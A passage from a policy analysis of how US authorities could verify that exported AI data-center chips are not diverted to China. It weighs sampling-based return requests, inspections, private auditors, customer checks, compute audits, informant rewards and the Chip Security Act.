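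Random sampling can reveal a large diversion with few requests:

Chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, the chance that 60 requests all happen to pick chips that are still there is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. BIS would therefore find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. Smaller diversions take more requests:

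| Share of chips missing | Requests for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the Malaysian operator had sold 40 of its 100 servers, six requests would probably be enough to expose it.

The number of requests needed to find a missing chip depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips, as long as that total is large. Sampling can therefore check a whole country with few requests, but it is less useful for finding a single owner that has diverted chips. If a country had 100,000 chips and one operator had diverted 1,000 of them, 60 requests across the country would find a missing chip only about 45 percent of the time. Asking every operator for 60 chips would work better, but an operator with 800 would have to send in 7.5 percent of them.

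Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on owners would be small because data centers already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would have about 450 ordinary replacements a year, so 60 requests wouldn't add much. The burden could be larger for Nvidia's newest rack systems, in which several processors share a board, because the owner might have to remove and ship the whole board.

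A smuggler with a cooperative buyer might also be able to return a chip before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But each request would require taking a server apart in China and smuggling the chip back into Malaysia, which would quickly become expensive. The smuggler could instead put the missing chip's label on another chip, so embassy staff would have to check the cryptographic identity as well as the serial number.

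BIS and the embassies would pay for storage, staff and any replacement chips they lent out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Owners would lose time and probably pay for shipping. They would also have to report each resale, and a false entry could be a violation in itself. A missing chip would be a strong lead, but BIS would still have to find out whether the owner had sold it, lost it or thrown it away.

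### Better inspections

A few changes that don't need new technology would make the current inspections harder to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald want the data center to send its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. Inspectors would then check the staff members' identities and examine labels for tampering. The best test is to switch on a server and verify its chips' identities cryptographically.

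A data center with weeks to prepare for a visit can borrow servers or build replicas. BIS could require buyers to consent to short-notice visits as a condition of the license, although the host government would still have to agree.

Video inspections cost less than in-person ones because nobody has to travel. In one version, fixed cameras watch the racks, and each camera is in view of another so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor tells them where to go. The main risk is that the video could be AI-generated. The auditor can make faking it harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

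In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons program. Chip inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because an empty rack at a declared site is a sign of diversion. But if they checked only declared sites, they could still miss chips that never had a declared foreign site, such as those a smuggler buys through an American company.

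BIS pays for its own inspections, and the data center bears the cost of any interruption they cause. The buyer is liable if it lied or moved the servers without a license, while the original seller is liable only for violations it knew about.

### Private auditors

BIS could check many more sites if private firms did some of the work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the agency accredit auditors to inspect data centers, review customer checks and trace shipping documents. No such system exists yet. The exporter or data center would pay, so audits could increase without a matching increase in BIS's budget.

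This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a company that pays for an audit usually wants a clean result. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the same problem in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

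BIS could copy this design by charging every large buyer a fee and choosing the auditor itself. Repeating some audits would take agents much less time than doing all of them. But auditing a chip owner may be harder than measuring smoke, since a smuggler can prepare a false site for the visit. An auditor in a small country might also depend on the operator's owners for other business.

BIS would have to decide what happens to an auditor who misses a diversion. The threat of losing accreditation would do little to deter an auditor near retirement, but few firms will take the job if they are liable for every missing chip. A sensible middle course would be to punish false reports and obvious carelessness but not an honest failure to spot a good replica. The exporter should remain responsible for red flags it sees itself, so that it can't buy a certificate and stop asking questions.

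### Stricter checks on customers

Chip sellers already check their customers, but often by collecting documents the customers supply. For riskier sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers identify the buyer's owners, executives, data center addresses and planned use, and screen the results with software that looks for hidden links to restricted companies. The seller would then certify to BIS that it had done the checks and resolved any red flags. BIS could automatically compare the certificates with export records to find large customers without one.

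A standard list of checks would settle much of what "robust due diligence" means, but a shell company can have a convincing ownership record. The software also depends on company registers that may be incomplete or out of date.

Buyers could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting their orders among several sellers, much as they could split orders to stay under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order limit. A shared database would expose this. Nvidia could also have learned from such a database about Super Micro's hold on Megaspeed.

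Sellers would pay for these checks and pass some of the cost on to buyers. Sellers would also be liable for false certificates, and perhaps for ignoring problems that accurate certificates revealed.

### Checks on rented computing power

Customer checks before a sale do little to control tenants who arrive later. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud providers' billing records and logs to see how much computing each customer received. They wrote before the November 2026 rule made this question urgent, and they would measure something different from what BIS now limits:

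Total computing = peak speed × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

A tenant renting 700 H100s, within the November limit, could carry out about 8.7 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. That is close to the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", as Ansari notes.

A customer can still split its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do about suspected fraud. This would help against a developer that rents 757 H100s from each of ten operators, but the providers would have to reveal their customers to one another.

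Checking what the tenant runs is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperating data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. The software distinguishes AI training from other kinds of computing, but applying the exception for recommender systems requires distinguishing one kind of AI from another.

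Future chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A secure version would therefore not help much with the rules BIS has to enforce in 2027.

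### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. An employee who helped pack the servers, for example, may be able to provide more information than any landmark server could.

Such rewards could be large enough to deter a smuggler. If the Malaysian operator in the earlier example sold 40 servers worth $280,000 each, the maximum civil fine would be twice their value, or $22.4 million, and an informant could receive between $2.2 million and $6.7 million. The operator's extra profit from the sale would be $4 million, which might not be enough to keep even one employee quiet.

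This works only if BIS collects the fine. For the trading company with $2 million in assets, the reward could be no more than $600,000. If the company emptied its accounts first, the informant would get nothing. A fixed payment for information that led officers to diverted chips would be more dependable, though the government would have to fund it.

Although violators would pay for the rewards, BIS would have to sort through the tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants on the same scale, received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Competitors might make false reports, and someone might join a smuggling scheme in order to report it. Informants also take serious risks. An American law against retaliation wouldn't protect a warehouse worker in Shenzhen and would do little for one in Kuala Lumpur.

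Rewards still seem to be one of the better options for combating smuggling, because they give BIS evidence about who knew what, which it can't get from a chip that has stopped responding.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on every exported AI data center chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In June, its sponsor offered a revised version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), for the annual defense bill. The revised version would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force.

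The required "chip security mechanism" could be any of the following:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the data center.
- Periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips.
- Timed replies to a trusted landmark server.
- Another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

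The Commerce Department could choose different methods for different regions and companies. Under the June text of the bill, a trusted American cloud company might only have to sign a statement, though news reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate.

Some critics want the bill to be stricter. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a data center could prepare for them. Rehman also objects that the March version made the registry optional and gave Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill.

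The June version also weakened the reporting requirement. Under the March text, as Rehman quotes it, the final rule had to require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, whereas under the June text the rule "may include" such a requirement. Without it, BIS might never find out that a data center had failed a check.

The June text also excludes chips inside the United States. Smugglers who buy from American sellers, as several of the accused allegedly did, would be unlikely to add a tracking system before exporting the chips. The bill would help in such cases only if manufacturers put the same firmware in every chip, including those for American customers. The requirement would cover chips already abroad only when someone reexported or transferred them.

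The bill has advanced quickly since Jensen Huang testified to Congress. It is part of the compromise text of the defense bill that the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8, which would also restrict what companies may sell to China. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the chip measures within days. Negotiators may have changed the terms of the June version, and the president still has to sign the result.

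If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, chips exported before December 2027 might not need any mechanism. Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require improved mechanisms.

### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalled that when he raised technical safeguards with Nvidia privately, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Nvidia's own product is better evidence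 than his recollection, and shows that at least some form of location checking is feasible on newer chips. "Untested" is still a fair description of a system that has to work against people trying to defeat it.

Security is a more serious concern. Any software that answers messages from outside gives hackers another way in, and a registry of the world's AI chips would be a valuable target for spies. Designers can reduce the first risk by limiting the software to signing random numbers. The June text says that it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but this doesn't stop Commerce from using its other powers to demand such features.

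Privacy depends on which system a data center uses. A timed reply contains no customer data, though regular checks would reveal where a company keeps its chips and when it moves them. Fleet Intelligence collects more, since it continuously sends Nvidia information about how the chips are running. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad. BIS could limit what it receives to a pass or fail result for each chip.

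Chip makers worry, with some reason, that foreign customers won't trust a product that reports to the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might have similar doubts and turn to Huawei, although they would then have to trust China's government instead.

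Tracking could also help sales if it replaced other restrictions. The June text calls for Commerce to consider more flexible export rules for chips that have the mechanisms. A Malaysian operator might accept a daily check in exchange for a faster license. The industry's objection would be much stronger if BIS added tracking and kept every existing requirement. The text would also allow Commerce, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis, to waive its requirements if they overburdened American companies competing with foreign chip makers.

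### Where the complexity goes

Most of these methods make some facts easier to establish, but they require someone to do new work and don't shorten the rules.

| Method | Fact it makes easier to establish | New work | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Whether a chip could be in China | Firmware, landmark servers and following up missed replies | Chip makers and BIS |
| Registry and return requests | Whether the owner still has its chips | Recording resales, and shipping and checking chips | Owners and US embassies |
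| Better inspections | Whether the servers are real and working | Travel, tests and unannounced visits | BIS |
| Private auditors | Whether a site's records are accurate | Audits, and checks on the auditors | Auditors and BIS |
| Standard customer checks | Whether a seller has done enough | Tracing owners and filing certificates | Sellers |
| Audits of rented computing power | How much a tenant has used | Detailed logs and information sharing | Cloud providers |
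| Rewards for informants | Where to look and who knew | Sorting tips | BIS |

Of these methods, only standard customer checks would clearly simplify the rules, because they would replace a vague duty with a list. They would also add paperwork to sales that raise no suspicion.

Timed replies move complexity into hardware, which is probably the best place for it, because a few chip makers would solve the technical problem once and honest owners would have little to do after that. Audits and return requests create work every year, so they make more sense as a response to a missed reply than as a routine for every site.

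The California exporter could not use any of the location methods to determine whether the tenant's parent company is in Shenzhen, whether two data centers are "linked" or whether a program is a recommender. Someone would still have to make those judgments. The Malaysian operator could still break the data center rule even if it proved every day that all 800 chips were in its building.
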